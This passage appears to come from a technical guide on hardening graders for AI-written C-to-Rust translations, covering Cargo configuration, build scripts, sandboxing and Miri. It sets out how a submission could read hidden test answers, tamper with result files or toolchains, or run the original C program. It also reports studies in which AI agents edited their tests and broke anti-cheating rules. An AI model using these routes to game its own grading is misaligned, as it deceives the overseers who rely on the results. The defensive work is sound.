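*Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2025) combines audits with other evidence, including download counts, authors' reputations and the results of analysis tools. It assigns a penalty to each possible reason for trusting a crate, with higher penalties for weaker reasons. It then finds the set of assumptions that implies the crate is safe and has the lowest total penalty.

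The worked example is `aho_corasick`, a text-search crate that depends on `memchr`. Trusting the two crates' authors adds 20 and 5 to the total, and two rules that infer a crate's safety from trust in its author add 10 each, for a total of 45. An argument from downloads totals 50: 30 for assuming that the crate has many downloads and 20 for assuming that this makes it safe. The tool reports the lower total, 45, and lists the assumptions behind it so that a reviewer can reject any that seem unreasonable.

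The default costs go up to 100, with a cost of 5 for a passed audit of the exact version and 20 for an audit of an earlier version. A second score measures reasons for distrust, and the two scores together determine a label from safe to critical. Hassnain and colleagues chose the defaults by trial and error, so any particular pass mark is hard to justify.

A test of the tool used imitations of 100 popular crates, which kept the original code but changed the name and author. The tool labeled most of them critical but labeled 25 safe, probably because those 25 had no side effects, such as file access, and only safe dependencies. It labeled `faster_log`, a real malicious crate, critical.

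The tool did much worse on known vulnerabilities. The researchers tested it on 592 crate versions listed in RustSec, Rust's advisory database, after removing the advisory information from its input. It labeled most of them safe or low severity, often because they were popular. It could label a widely used `-sys` crate the same way for the same reason, even if most of the code the crate brings in is C.

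Cackle uses permissions instead. A developer specifies which crates may use unsafe code or sensitive functions, such as those that access files or the network, and Cackle checks the build against these rules. It could flag a text parser that unexpectedly opened a network connection. But once a crate has permission to use unsafe code, Cackle doesn't check whether that code is correct.

### Local, patched and renamed crates

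A dependency can be a crate in a local folder instead of one from a registry. This is called a path dependency, and the folder may be outside the translated package. One of Rust's tests for Cargo builds a package called `foo` with a dependency at `../bar`, which has its own lint settings. A grader that scanned only `foo` would miss any unsafe code in `bar`.

Building in a fresh container stops this if the grader copies in only the package's own folder, because Cargo can't find `../bar`. But the helper crate could still be inside the submission, in a folder that a scanner ignores, such as one for examples or build output. The grader should therefore take its list of crates from `cargo metadata`, which gives the location of every package's manifest. The compiler can also record which source files it reads, which reveals any outside the expected folders.

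Cargo doesn't cap lints for path dependencies, as a developer notes in the forum thread *Hide warnings in non-workspace path dependencies?*, so a grader's `-F unsafe_code` flag applies to them. But if a translator moves a helper crate from a local path to a git repository, Cargo caps its lints and the flag no longer bans unsafe code in it. A simple rule is to reject git dependencies and treat every local crate as part of the translation.

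Manifests can also make one crate look like another:

- **Renaming:** a manifest can give a crate a different local name, so an entry called `memchr` may refer to an unrelated package. The output of `cargo metadata` includes the real name.
- **Patching:** a `[patch]` table replaces a registry crate with another copy that can have the same name and version. A Cargo configuration file can do this too. The grader should check each package's source and reject submitted patches.
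- **Vendoring:** a project can include copies of its dependencies' source code. Cargo compares each file with a checksum stored alongside it, but someone who edits the file can also edit the checksum. The grader should discard these copies and use its own.

### Choosing a dependency policy

The simplest policy is to allow no dependencies beyond the standard library and the translation's own crates. `sum_csv` needs no others, because a short loop can find the commas and the terminating zero. The grader can then apply the unsafe-code ban to the whole core without reviewing third-party code.

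In a larger program, the translator may have to write its own compression, encryption or regular-expression code, which could be much worse than a well-tested crate. New cryptographic code might produce correct output but reveal secret keys through its running time, and tests that compare outputs would miss this. A well-reviewed crate could be safer, even if it contains some unsafe code.

This objection is weaker when the original C code includes the component. A program with its own compression routine, for example, gives the translator code to translate and tests to compare against. If the program instead links an outside library, banning dependencies turns translation into a separate development project. As with system libraries, a reasonable compromise is to allow a dependency only where the original used an outside library.

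The grader can manage such exceptions with an allowlist of exact dependency versions and features. It records them in its own lock file, supplies their source code, and builds with Cargo's `--locked` and `--offline` options, so Cargo can't use other versions or download anything. For `sum_csv`, the grader could audit and approve one version of `memchr`, then reuse that audit for every later translation.

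The main drawback is the work of auditing crates and keeping the list current. *state of the rust ecosystem* (2025) examined 59,584 crates with more than 10,000 downloads and found that 38.6% had gone over two years without an update. An audit of such a crate stays current for longer, but a fix may be slow to arrive if someone finds a flaw. Freezing versions also delays the adoption of fixes after their release, so the grader should keep checking the approved versions against security advisories. Translators need to see the list in advance, or they may fail for choosing a good crate that isn't on it.

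The third policy allows any dependency but scores the unsafe code in the whole dependency tree. It requires less preparation than an allowlist, but the score is hard to interpret. A version of `sum_csv` that uses `memchr` would score worse than one with a simple loop, even though `memchr` has had far more testing than most new code. A translator could improve its score by replacing good crates with poor code of its own.

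Scoring dependencies by their number of unsafe operations can also favor C over Rust. A compression library written in Rust might contain hundreds of unsafe operations, while a thin wrapper around zlib contains only a few, because the count excludes C code. A grader that uses this score must first reject bundled and linked C. Even then, the score is more useful for comparing translations of the same program than as a pass mark, since a reviewer can use a sudden increase to identify which dependency to examine.

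## Code that runs during the build and can reach the grader

Build scripts and procedural macros can bring C into a program. An untrusted translation can also use them to reach the grader, because they run before the first test starts.

According to Rust's documentation, a build script starts in the package's source folder and should change files only in an output folder that Cargo assigns. Cargo does not enforce this convention. Procedural macros run as part of the compiler and can open any file it can, so Rust's *Procedural Macros* warns that they raise the same security concerns as build scripts.

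Some checks that appear only to read the code also run it. Clippy, `cargo check` and tools that expand macros execute procedural macros and build scripts. A grader that applies the `unsafe_code` lint, or expands macros to look for extern blocks, may therefore run part of the submission. In the April 2026 forum thread *Build Security*, one participant points out that even opening a project in an editor can run such code.

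### What build-time code can reach

Suppose a grader builds and tests translations on one machine, under one user account. Build-time code can then use everything that the account can use:

| Within reach | What build-time code could do |
|---|---|
| test inputs and expected outputs | copy the answers into the translation |
| test harness | change the comparison so that it always succeeds |
| result file | replace a failure with a pass |
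| Rust tools and caches | alter programs that later checks rely on |
| environment variables | read access tokens or the locations of hidden files |

Held-out tests can't show that a translation is correct if its build can read the expected outputs. A build script for `sum_csv` could read the hidden test vectors and generate a Rust file containing their answers, and the finished program would pass every vector.

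The grader writes the result after the build, but a build script can start another program that keeps running, waits for the result file and edits it. The `cargo` and `rustc` commands usually sit in the user's home folder, where a build script can replace them. A replaced command would affect every later submission on that machine.

Procedural macros can also write to the compiler's output, so a grader that searches that output for lint errors may match text that the submission printed.

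People who compile other developers' code already face these risks. A maintainer of cargo-quickinstall warns in *Sandbox build.rs (and possibly proc-macro) by providing a runner as env variable* that build-time code could try to get the build service's access tokens or interfere with the workflow.

AI models have tampered with their own grading. In *ImpossibleBench*, for example, some edited their tests unless the files were read-only. The experiment did not involve Rust builds, but a build script gives a translator similar access. Making test files read-only protects them less if the submission's code runs under the account that owns them, because that account can make them writable again.

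### Cargo configuration

A submission can change the build without containing any build-time Rust code. Cargo reads settings from `.cargo/config.toml`, and some of them name programs for Cargo to run. RelunSec argues in *The bypass for sandboxing wasm build.rs* that sandboxing build scripts would leave this route open. Another participant replied that dependencies cannot set this file, so it matters only to someone who runs Cargo inside an untrusted project. A grader may run Cargo this way.

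Rust's *Configuration* documents the following settings as of November 2026. For each one, the grader should either supply its own value or make sure Cargo ignores the submission's.

| Setting | What it controls | Grader's policy |
|---|---|---|
| `build.rustc`, `build.rustc-wrapper` | the program that Cargo runs as the compiler | ignore |
| `target.<tuple>.linker` | the linker | supply |
| `target.<tuple>.runner` | a program that `cargo run` and `cargo test` use to start the translation | ignore, and start the translation directly |
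| `build.rustflags` | compiler flags, including lint levels | supply |
| `[env]` | environment variables during the build | supply |
| `[profile]` | optimization, overflow checks and symbol stripping | supply |
| `[source]`, `[patch]`, `paths` | where the code of dependencies comes from | supply |
| `resolver.lockfile-path` (Rust 1.97 or later) | which lock file Cargo uses | supply |
| `include` | further configuration files to load | ignore |

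Deleting submitted configuration files is safer than overriding individual settings, because an override leaves every other setting in place. The grader should delete both `.cargo/config` and `.cargo/config.toml`, because Cargo accepts either name and uses the one without the extension if both exist.

Cargo also looks for configuration in every parent folder. If a build script leaves a configuration file in a shared parent folder, that file can change later builds in any folder below it.

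The grader's own settings should not go in Cargo's home folder, because that folder has the lowest priority of all the places Cargo looks for settings. Environment variables take priority over configuration files, and the `--config` command-line option takes priority over both.

Another useful precaution is to put the submitted crates inside a workspace that the grader owns and run Cargo from the workspace root, because Cargo currently ignores configuration files inside member crates when run from there.

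Cargo takes compiler flags from only one of four sources and checks the environment variable `CARGO_ENCODED_RUSTFLAGS` first, so if the grader sets that variable, Cargo ignores any flags in the submission's configuration. If the grader also uses the `--target` option, Cargo does not pass the variable's flags to build scripts or procedural macros, so a ban on unsafe code imposed through those flags would not cover either.

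Some checking tools need nightly versions of Rust, which make the problem worse. Rust's *Unstable Features* explains that in these versions, the same configuration file can switch on Cargo's experimental options.

### Profiles and source replacement

A profile is a group of build settings, such as those for debug or release builds. A submission can define profiles in its manifest or in a configuration file, and their settings can change test results. For example, turning off overflow checks would hide the panic that a plain `+` in `sum_csv` can cause in a normal debug build.

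In a workspace, Cargo uses the profiles in the root manifest and ignores those in the members' manifests, but a configuration file can override the root profiles. The grader therefore has to write the root manifest and delete any submitted configuration files. It should publish the settings in advance and test with overflow checks both on and off.

Source replacement makes Cargo get crates from another location, such as a local folder. According to Rust's *Source Replacement*, Cargo assumes that the replacement contains exactly the same code as the original source. A submission could violate this assumption by redirecting `memchr` to an altered copy. The grader should configure source replacement itself so that Cargo uses copies the grader has reviewed.

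### Toolchain files

Rustup, the standard installer for Rust, can keep several toolchains (versions of the compiler with their accompanying tools) on one machine. Rust's *Overrides* describes how a project can select one with a file called `rust-toolchain.toml` or `rust-toolchain`.

A submission can weaken a check by selecting an older compiler. Rust 1.97, for example, lacks the change in 1.98 that made the `unsafe_code` lint reject the `naked` attribute. The toolchain file can also give the absolute path of a toolchain on disk, so a translator that knew where the grader would unpack the submission could supply its own compiler.

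If the selected version is missing, running `cargo` downloads it by default. The rustup developers plan to keep this behavior in version 1.30, according to rami3l's *Rustup update* (2026). Automatic installation is deprecated only for certain other commands, according to Rust Blog's *Announcing rustup 1.29.1* (2026). A grader can switch off automatic installation by setting `RUSTUP_AUTO_INSTALL` to 0 (Rust Blog, *Announcing rustup 1.28.1*, 2025). Switching it off is worthwhile even for official versions because rustup does not yet check the signatures of what it downloads, according to Rust's *Introduction*.

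A version given on the command line takes priority over any toolchain file. From its own workspace folder, a grader could therefore start the build like this:

```sh
RUSTUP_AUTO_INSTALL=0 cargo +1.100.1 build --release \
    --locked --offline --config ./grader.toml
```

### Rust's plans to sandbox build-time code

For several years, Rust's developers have considered running build-time code in a sandbox, which limits what a program can access. *Explore sandboxed build scripts*, a 2024 Rust project goal, calls an unsandboxed build script "effectively an enormous unsafe block" that the community cannot realistically review.

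In *Sandboxed and Deterministic Proc Macro using Wasm*, Mishra set out in 2024 to compile procedural macros to WebAssembly, a format in which programs can access only what their host provides. A macro would exchange code with the compiler and have access to nothing else. By August 2026, the compiler had an experimental option for such macros, described in Rust's *wasm-proc-macros*. The compiler still accepts ordinary macros when the option is on, so the option alone does not protect a grader.

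Cargo had no comparable option for build scripts. One participant in the *Build Security* thread writes that Rust's developers have accepted sandboxing in principle and that the main obstacle is implementing it. The experimental `host.runner` setting lets people try their own sandbox for build scripts.

Other participants disagree about whether the work is worthwhile. One objects that it would take a huge effort and cover only the build, and prefers tools such as Cackle that also restrict what the finished program can do. Another doubts that sandboxing build scripts will work, because those that link system libraries need to search the machine and may compile arbitrary code. But they support sandboxing macros, which are harder to review.

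In *Build Security*, a developer describes early work on lists of the build scripts and macros that a project permits. The developer also reports that Rust's security experts do not want to treat the compiler as an official barrier against untrusted code.

Related changes were also still under discussion. In May and June 2026, threads on Rust Internals covered limiting Cargo's search of parent folders and separating downloads from builds. In late July, Barretto (2026) was still asking in *Cargo security wishlist* for Rust to disable build scripts and procedural macros by default. For now, a grader has to provide its own sandbox.

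### Defenses, from weakest to strongest

#### Manifests and configuration that the grader owns

The grader can write the manifests itself and copy in only the translator's Rust source files. It can set `build = false` to disable build scripts, list only approved dependencies, and leave out the `proc-macro` setting that a crate needs to define procedural macros. The translation's own crates then cannot run code during the build, though approved dependencies still may.

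The compiler can still copy outside data into the program through Rust's built-in macros. `include_bytes!` copies a file, and `env!` copies an environment variable. If the hidden test vectors are readable during the build, a translation can include them this way without running any code during the build. A submission could also exploit a compiler bug.

#### An offline sandbox without test data

The next step is to build the translation in a sandbox that contains no test data or access tokens, so that code running during the build can't steal them. A participant in the *Build Security* thread suggests blocking network access, access to hidden files, and writes outside the build folder. The grader should also set a time limit, because a macro that loops forever will hang the compiler.

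Code that runs inside the sandbox can still tamper with the program being built or with the compiler's messages, so the grader should not rely on lint results from a sandbox where the translator's macros have run.

TRACTOR keeps its test vectors out of the translators' containers, but Test Runner builds the translations later. Okhravi and colleagues describe running the vectors in containers, but they don't mention a container for the build. Anyone who reuses these tools should check what a build script could reach.

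#### Transferring only the finished program

After the build, the grader can copy out the expected executable or library and destroy the sandbox. Destroying the sandbox removes background processes, altered tools and any configuration files that the build left behind. The grader should check that the executable or library is a regular file, because a symbolic link could point to something else on the grader's machine.

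The transferred file is still untrusted. If build-time code changed it, it may contain machine code that does not match the source the grader checked.

#### A fresh environment for testing

Testing each program in a new container prevents one submission from affecting the next. A new container for each test vector, as in TRACTOR, also stops a program from saving information during one test and using it in another.

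This does not protect anything the grader places in the container. If the expected outputs are there, the program can read them while it runs. The container should hold only the program, the current input and any files the original program would need.

#### A verdict from a separate process

The strongest arrangement keeps the expected outputs and the result file outside the container. A separate process sends in the input, collects the output, compares it with the expected output and records the result. It treats missing or malformed output as a failure, so a submission cannot pass by stopping the test early.

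Libraries need extra care because a harness loads them into its own process. An unsafe wrapper can then overwrite the harness's memory, including a stored answer or a verdict. The harness should only call the function and pass on the raw result, and a process outside the harness should compare that result with the expected answer.

The translation could still escape the container through a flaw in the operating system's kernel, which the container shares with its host. A virtual machine reduces this risk because it has its own kernel. Even without escaping, the translation can use whatever the container makes available, since safe Rust can open files and start other programs.

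## What safe Rust can still do through the operating system

Safe Rust's guarantee covers what happens inside a program, but not what the operating system does when the program asks it to open a file, use the network or start another program. The standard library offers most of these requests, known as system calls, as safe functions. A translation with no unsafe code and no C in its build can therefore still run C code, and on Linux it can also corrupt its own memory.

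### Handing the work to another program

`std::process::Command`, the usual way to start a program from Rust, needs no `unsafe` block. A command-line version of `sum_csv` could pass its input to the original C program and print the result. If the original is not on the test machine, the translation could include the C source as a string and compile it there during the first test. It could also pass the input to an interpreter such as Python or awk.

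A translation written in safe Rust could compile the original C code at run time and run it in a separate process. Its output would be right even on held-out inputs, and it would pass the build checks because the C code never goes through the linker. Removing the C compiler from the build machine does not prevent this if the tests run on a machine that has one.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran four models as coding agents on ProgramBench tasks and sorted the rule-breaking runs by method. Some agents submitted a thin wrapper that ran the supplied program. Others wrote their program in Python or another language the task didn't call for, and hid it behind a little Rust or C.

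The instructions forbade wrapping the supplied program, but stating a rule is not enough. On two of the tasks, 12 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 broke the anti-cheating rules. In 10 of those runs, the model first broke them while the full instructions were still in its context.

### Writing to the program's own memory

Linux gives a running program access to its own memory as a file, `/proc/self/mem`. Each position in the file corresponds to a memory address, so writing bytes at a position changes whatever the program stores there. Safe Rust code can open the file, move to a position and write. It can also obtain a variable's address, because only following a raw pointer requires unsafe code.

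The compiler cannot connect a write through the memory file with the variable it changes. Suppose `sum_csv` keeps its input in a vector, Rust's growable array, and the program uses the memory file to replace the vector's recorded length with a larger one. Rust's bounds checks then use the false length, so the loop can read past the end of the buffer, as it could in C.

Hassnain and Stanford (2024), in *Counterexamples in Safe Rust*, used the memory file to read and write outside a vector. They also changed a variable by having the program start the debugger GDB and attach it to the program itself, although this needed administrator rights.

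The best-known demonstration is an older crate called totally-safe-transmute, named after `transmute`, an unsafe function that reinterprets a value's bytes as another type. The crate uses an enum, a type whose value is one of several variants, and a stored number records which one. The crate changes that number through the memory file, so Rust reads the data as the wrong type. RustSec's *totally-safe-transmute allows transmuting any type to any other type in safe Rust* (2025) calls the crate a toy that nobody should use and says the underlying soundness issue "will never get fixed".

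The standard library's documentation has addressed the memory file since June 2022. Rust's *Module io* treats the file as an entity outside the program, even when the program itself controls it, and groups it with debugging interfaces and people with physical access to the hardware. Functions that can open the file may therefore remain safe. Preventing such access requires a sandbox, which the standard library does not try to provide.

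### Is this a hole in Rust?

In the forum thread *Proposal to organize bounty for Linux kernel patch*, the first participant argues that the honest solution would be to mark Rust's function for opening files as unsafe. Because that is hard in practice, they propose a reward for a change to Linux instead. Another participant points out that using the memory file requires no debugger, extra privileges or second process, so it is hard to dismiss as outside interference.

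*Meeting proposal*, a discussion paper for Rust's developers, raises the same difficulty with two examples. One is a safe function that copies an ordinary file onto the memory file. The other is a general copying tool, which can corrupt its own memory if a user enters those two paths, even though the tool's author has done nothing wrong.

The opposing argument is that there is no sensible place to stop. A program could also overwrite a library file it is using, or send a network request that makes another program alter the sender's memory. *TWiR quote of the week* argues that closing every such route would mean banning debuggers from changing memory or marking every function with outside effects as unsafe. Almost every useful program would then need unsafe code, so a reviewer would learn very little from the label.

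The two sides in the bounty thread also disagree about programs that write to their own memory by accident. One side argues that an attacker could cause this by planting a symbolic link, a file name that redirects to another file. The other replies that an attacker with that much control could just as easily redirect the write to a startup script.

The standard library's position seems reasonable for ordinary developers, since nobody writes to this file by mistake in normal code. It is less reassuring for a grader, as with the compiler bugs, and several participants in the thread say that protection against deliberate misuse requires a sandbox, however "unsafe" is defined. Starting another program deserves more of the grader's effort than the memory file does, because it can replace the whole translation in a few lines. The memory file is mainly useful for getting C-style pointers under a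 ban on unsafe code.

### Checking which functions the code calls

If a grader supplies a list of functions and types, such as `std::process::Command`, Clippy can report every use of them. As with other lints, the grader also has to remove any `allow` attributes.

This check catches a translation that starts programs directly, but not one that does so through a dependency. Hassnain and Stanford searched for public functions whose arguments could trigger such behavior and found 16 cases of command execution in the 500 most downloaded crates and 13 in 500 random ones.

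File functions are harder to ban because many programs need them. A list cannot allow ordinary files and exclude the memory file, since a program can build the path at runtime or reach it through a symbolic link with a harmless name.

Permission checkers such as Cackle also cover dependencies. Cargo Scan, which was still in development when Hassnain and Stanford used it, lists each crate's file access, network access and command execution for a reviewer. But a translated file utility needs permission to write files, and that permission is usually broad enough to include the file that exposes the process's memory.

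Tools that look for memory errors do not reliably catch these loopholes. Hassnain and Stanford tried five analysis and verification tools, including Miri, on their examples. None clearly detected the two examples that used the memory file or the one that started GDB.

### Limiting what the program can reach

The simplest defense against outside programs is to remove any that a translation could use. The test container should not hold a compiler, an interpreter, a shell, the original program or another version of the same tool. Otherwise, a translation of `sort` could call the system's own `sort`.

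A translation could still carry a compiled program in its data, write it to disk and run it. The grader can configure Linux to refuse to run programs from writable folders. This setting does not cover files that exist only in memory, and Salle and colleagues report that agents used such files to smuggle in a copy of the supplied program.

#### System-call filters

Linux's seccomp filters can refuse chosen system calls, including `execve` and `execveat`, which load a new program. Refusing both prevents the translation from running a smuggled program, wherever that program is stored. The grader needs a supervising process that allows the first such call, which starts the translation, and refuses the rest. For a library, the filter has to apply to the harness that loads it.

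A seccomp filter can examine the numbers passed to a system call but not the text they point to, so it cannot allow `sort` while blocking `cc`, or recognize the path of the memory file. Ratiu, who wrote a Linux patch to restrict that file, notes that seccomp cannot generally block writes to it and that the kernel does not let administrators change its permissions. SELinux, a system of access rules for Linux, can restrict access to the memory files of all processes. If a program does not need `/proc`, a grader can leave that folder out of the container.

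The setting that Ratiu added, `proc_mem.force_override`, would not protect the vector in the `sum_csv` example, because the vector is in ordinary writable memory. The setting only restricts writes to read-only memory, which Linux has traditionally allowed through the memory file. It can limit these writes to debuggers or forbid them. Brauner (2024), in *proc*, accepted the patch with the old behavior as the default, because changing it could break GDB and other software. A kernel test in Polensky (2026), in *ptrace*, checks that Linux rejects a write to read-only memory when the restriction is on.

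A complete ban would also break existing software. Torvalds explained in *proc* (2018) that some programs deliberately use this file to change memory they otherwise keep read-only.

#### Monitoring processes

During each test, the grader should also record every call that loads a program, anywhere in the container. Counting child processes is not enough, because a program can replace itself with another without creating a child, as the ProgramBench wrappers did.

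Monitoring covers only what happens during the tests. It also misses work done by a service that was already running, so the container should have no network access and no connection to services on the host.

### Programs that need to start processes or write files

A ban on starting programs would reject faithful translations of some C software. Awk, one of the interpreters that Wang and colleagues translated, lets a script run other commands, and Git opens the user's text editor. In such cases the C program can set the limits. The grader runs both versions on the same input in identical containers, records their system calls with a tool such as strace, and compares the effects:

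| Effect | Rule for the Rust program |
|---|---|
| starting a program | only programs that the C version started, with the same arguments |
| creating, changing or deleting a file | the same files, contents and permissions |
| connecting to the network | only the C version's destinations |
| sending a signal to a process | the same signal and target |
| opening a process's memory file | only if the C version did |

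The first rule is an upper limit. If the C version runs the `sort` program and the Rust version sorts the data itself, the translation is arguably an improvement. The grader should also ignore the extra shell that C's `system` function uses to start a program, since Rust can start the program directly. The rule for files is stricter because files are part of the program's output, and TRACTOR already compares file changes.

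The grader should apply the rules to each input separately, so that one awk script that legitimately runs a compiler doesn't allow the translation to run it for every other script. The grader can also replace each permitted program with a stand-in that records its arguments and returns fixed output, which keeps real compilers out of the container.

Comparing every system call in order would cause many false alarms, because the C and Rust versions may read a file in pieces of different sizes or request memory at different times. *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, from corrode, notes that C code tends to keep a file or folder open and refer to it by a number called a file descriptor, while Rust's most convenient functions look up the path again each time.

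### Operating-system bugs in honest translations

A translation can also introduce a security flaw at this boundary without any attempt to game the checks. Research on which C vulnerabilities survive translation offers little help here. In *SafeTrans*, Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) had six language models translate 2,653 C programs in which an analysis tool had found 10,375 potential vulnerabilities. Three checking tools found none in the Rust, but a manual review of two kinds of vulnerability showed that arithmetic overflows often survived and null-pointer errors sometimes did.

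None of the kinds of vulnerability the paper lists concerns file permissions, paths or processes. This may be because, according to the paper's first version, *SafeTrans* (2025), the programs are mostly competition entries that read standard input or simple files. An overflow that survives translation could still matter if the program passes the result to the operating system, for example as a file size or process number, but the study did not test this.

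Better evidence comes from uutils, a Rust version of the GNU coreutils, which are basic Unix commands such as `cp` and `rm`. Experienced developers wrote it, but like an AI translation, it aims to match established C programs. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) reports that a security audit found 113 issues, 44 of which received public vulnerability numbers. None of those 44 was a memory-safety bug, according to corrode, and many arose where the programs interact with the operating system.

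Comparing the system calls made by the C and Rust programs would expose some of these bugs. GNU's `kill -1` treats `-1` as a signal number and requires a process ID. The uutils version sent a signal to every process visible to it. Running the command once in each version, inside an isolated container, would reveal the difference.

The uutils version of `chroot`, a command that restricts a program to one folder, looked up the user's name after entering that folder. It could therefore load library files that an attacker had placed there and run them with full administrator rights. The GNU version looks up the name first. Both versions can produce the same output in an ordinary test, but the order of their recorded calls differs.

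The hardest bugs to catch are races between two uses of the same path. The uutils `install` command deleted the destination file and then created a new one at that path. Between the two steps, an attacker could put a symbolic link there and make a privileged program overwrite a system file. Comparing file changes would miss the flaw, because the GNU and uutils versions leave the same files behind when nobody interferes. The recorded calls show that the path is used twice, but a reviewer has to judge whether an attacker could exploit the gap. Ubuntu 26.04 still uses the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` because of races like this.

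## Miri and sanitizers as tests for undefined behavior

Unsafe code can break Rust's rules without changing a program's output, so comparing outputs with the C version misses some memory errors. Miri and sanitizers check for such errors while a program runs. Miri interprets Rust code and checks each step, while sanitizers are checks that a compiler builds into an ordinary program. Safe Rust rarely contains such errors, so these tools are most useful to a grader on the C wrapper and on dependencies that contain unsafe code.

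### How Miri works

Miri executes MIR, a simpler form of the program that the Rust compiler creates before it produces machine code. In *Miri*, Jung, Kimock and colleagues (2026) explain that MIR still contains the program's types. Miri turns off MIR optimizations because they could remove undefined behavior before Miri can check for it.

Machine code treats memory as one long row of bytes, whereas Miri divides it into allocations, one for each variable or block of heap memory, and records which bytes the program has initialized. A pointer in Miri has an address and a provenance, which normally identifies the allocation the pointer came from. On each access, Miri checks that the allocation still exists, the access stays inside it and the address is correctly aligned.

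Provenance matters because a pointer can hold a valid address and still not be allowed to access the memory there. Suppose a program has two variables, `x` and `y`, and adds the distance between them to a pointer to `y`. The result holds the address of `x`, but the compiler assumes that a pointer derived from `y` can't change `x`. Jung and colleagues show that an optimized build may write through this pointer and still read the old value of `x`. Miri reports the write as an error.

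C programs sometimes convert a pointer to an integer and back, and a literal translation may do the same. Miri then cannot determine which allocation the pointer came from. It warns the user and allows the pointer to access any allocation whose address the program has converted to an integer, so it may miss errors in such code.

Miri also checks that values fit their types. A `bool` must be 0 or 1, for example, so a wrapper that reads a C flag as a `bool` causes undefined behavior if the C program stored 2. According to the project's own description (Rust's *Miri*), the tool also checks the preconditions of certain functions, such as a fast copy function that forbids overlapping source and destination.

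Miri and sanitizers can also report memory leaks and data races, in which threads access the same data without coordination. Leaks are not undefined behavior, and some C programs deliberately leave memory for the operating system to reclaim when they exit, so a grader should not reject a translation for a leak that the C version also has.

### Aliasing rules

While a mutable reference is in use, Rust forbids any other access to the same data. The compiler enforces this rule in safe code and relies on it when optimizing, but unsafe code can break it with raw pointers. Miri can check such code against either of two models of the rule.

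Stacked Borrows keeps a stack for each memory location, listing the pointers that may access it. Creating a reference adds an entry, and using an older pointer can remove the entries above its own. Suppose a wrapper creates a raw pointer from a mutable reference, creates a second mutable reference from the first, and then writes through the raw pointer. Creating the second reference uses the first, which removes the raw pointer's entry, so Miri reports the write.

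Tree Borrows is newer than Stacked Borrows and accepts more programs. It uses a tree to record which pointer came from which. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) connected Miri to an interpreter for compiled C code and found 46 cases of undefined or undesired behavior in 37 Rust libraries. Many of these cases broke the aliasing rules, but Tree Borrows was much more permissive about them than Stacked Borrows.

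Rust's definition of undefined behavior is not yet settled, so a reasonable policy is to reject code that breaks Tree Borrows and send code that breaks only Stacked Borrows to a reviewer.

### Results on published crates

Jung and colleagues ran Miri on the test suites of about 100,000 widely downloaded crates, which took 11 days. The table below shows the results for the 59,136 crates that built and had tests. A crate with several problems is listed under undefined behavior if it had any.

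| Result | Share of crates |
|---|---:|
| all tests passed | 51.8% |
| undefined behavior | 7.8% |
| unsupported operation | 21.7% |
| timeout | 5.9% |
| documentation examples did not build | 7.8% |
| other failure | 4.9% |

The 7.8% with undefined behavior amounts to 4,595 crates. A grader that allows dependencies should run Miri on each one before approving it, or a translation may fail because of an existing error in an approved crate.

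Miri is also slow. On a simple loop over an array, it took 3,000 to 7,000 times as long as an unoptimized native program. At that rate, a 10-millisecond test would take 30 to 70 seconds. Jung and colleagues consider Miri too slow for typical fuzzing, so a grader needs a smaller set of short tests.

They also describe eight real bugs that Miri found, including some that a C wrapper could easily repeat. The popular crate `rand` read from misaligned addresses on x86 processors because its developers thought this was allowed. Rust forbids such reads even though the hardware permits them. Another crate, `rkyv`, requested memory with 16-byte alignment but released it as if it had 1-byte alignment. A wrapper that passes memory between C and Rust can make a similar mistake.

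Rust has no complete definition of undefined behavior, so Miri checks the assumptions that current compilers make. Future compilers may make different assumptions, so a grader should rerun Miri after updating the compiler.

### What sanitizers add

The best-known sanitizer, AddressSanitizer, marks the memory around each block as off-limits. It reports any access to that memory or to memory the program has freed. MemorySanitizer detects uses of uninitialized memory, and ThreadSanitizer detects data races. Each slows a program by less than a factor of ten, according to Jung and colleagues.

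Their main advantage over Miri is that they work on C as well as Rust. In *Crustify*, Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues (2026) use them to test Rust interfaces to C libraries, where an error may start in one language and take effect in the other. But sanitizers work on a later form of the program that has lost some of Rust's type and pointer information, so they miss several errors that Miri can detect:

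| Error | Miri | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| access outside a block or after its release, in Rust | yes | AddressSanitizer |
| the same error in C code that Rust calls | no | AddressSanitizer |
| use of uninitialized memory | yes | MemorySanitizer |
| data race | yes | ThreadSanitizer |
| signed integer overflow in C | no | UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer |
| invalid value, such as a `bool` of 2 | yes | none |
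| pointer that strays into another live block | yes | none |
| broken aliasing rules | yes | BorrowSanitizer (in development) |

A grader can't turn on all the sanitizers at once because some, such as AddressSanitizer and ThreadSanitizer, need separate builds. MemorySanitizer gives false alarms unless every library in the program is also built with its checks, so Momeu and colleagues left it out.

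Developers interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* often asked for a version of Miri that could follow a program across the boundary between Rust and C. BorrowSanitizer addresses this request by checking the Tree Borrows rules across that boundary, but Momeu and colleagues found it slow and saw false alarms there.

### Why safe code leaves little to find

Suppose a translation's core and all its dependencies contain no unsafe code. Miri could then find undefined behavior only if the standard library or the compiler had a bug, or if unsafe code had slipped past the ban, for example through a macro.

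Such a core is therefore almost certain to pass, so a clean run is very weak evidence of its quality. The version of `sum_csv` that always returns 0 would pass, and so would the one that keeps all the program's data in one large array.

Miri can still expose some ordinary mistakes in safe code. In *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)*, Jung (2025) explains that Miri sometimes makes a read or write process only part of a buffer, as a real operating system may. This can catch a translation that assumes one call always handles all the data.

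Miri also randomly varies the precision of some floating-point operations. Under Miri, a correct translation of TRACTOR's Perlin noise library might give slightly different numbers from the C version, so the grader should compare outputs in a normal run.

These benefits don't justify running a large test suite on the core when it takes several thousand times as long as normal. The time is better spent on the wrapper, which is usually short. A few small inputs can exercise each exported function.

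### Testing a wrapper that assumes a false length

The wrapper described earlier, which always creates a 4,096-byte slice, shows what these tools can add:

```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn sum_csv(buf: *const c_char) -> u32 {
    // Wrong: the caller never promised 4,096 readable bytes.
    let text = unsafe {
        std::slice::from_raw_parts(buf.cast::<u8>(), 4096)
    };
    sum_bytes(text)
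}

#[test]
fn exact_size_buffer() {
    let buf: Box<[u8]> = Box::from(*b"1,23\0");
    let sum = unsafe { sum_csv(buf.as_ptr().cast()) };
    assert_eq!(sum, 24);
}
```

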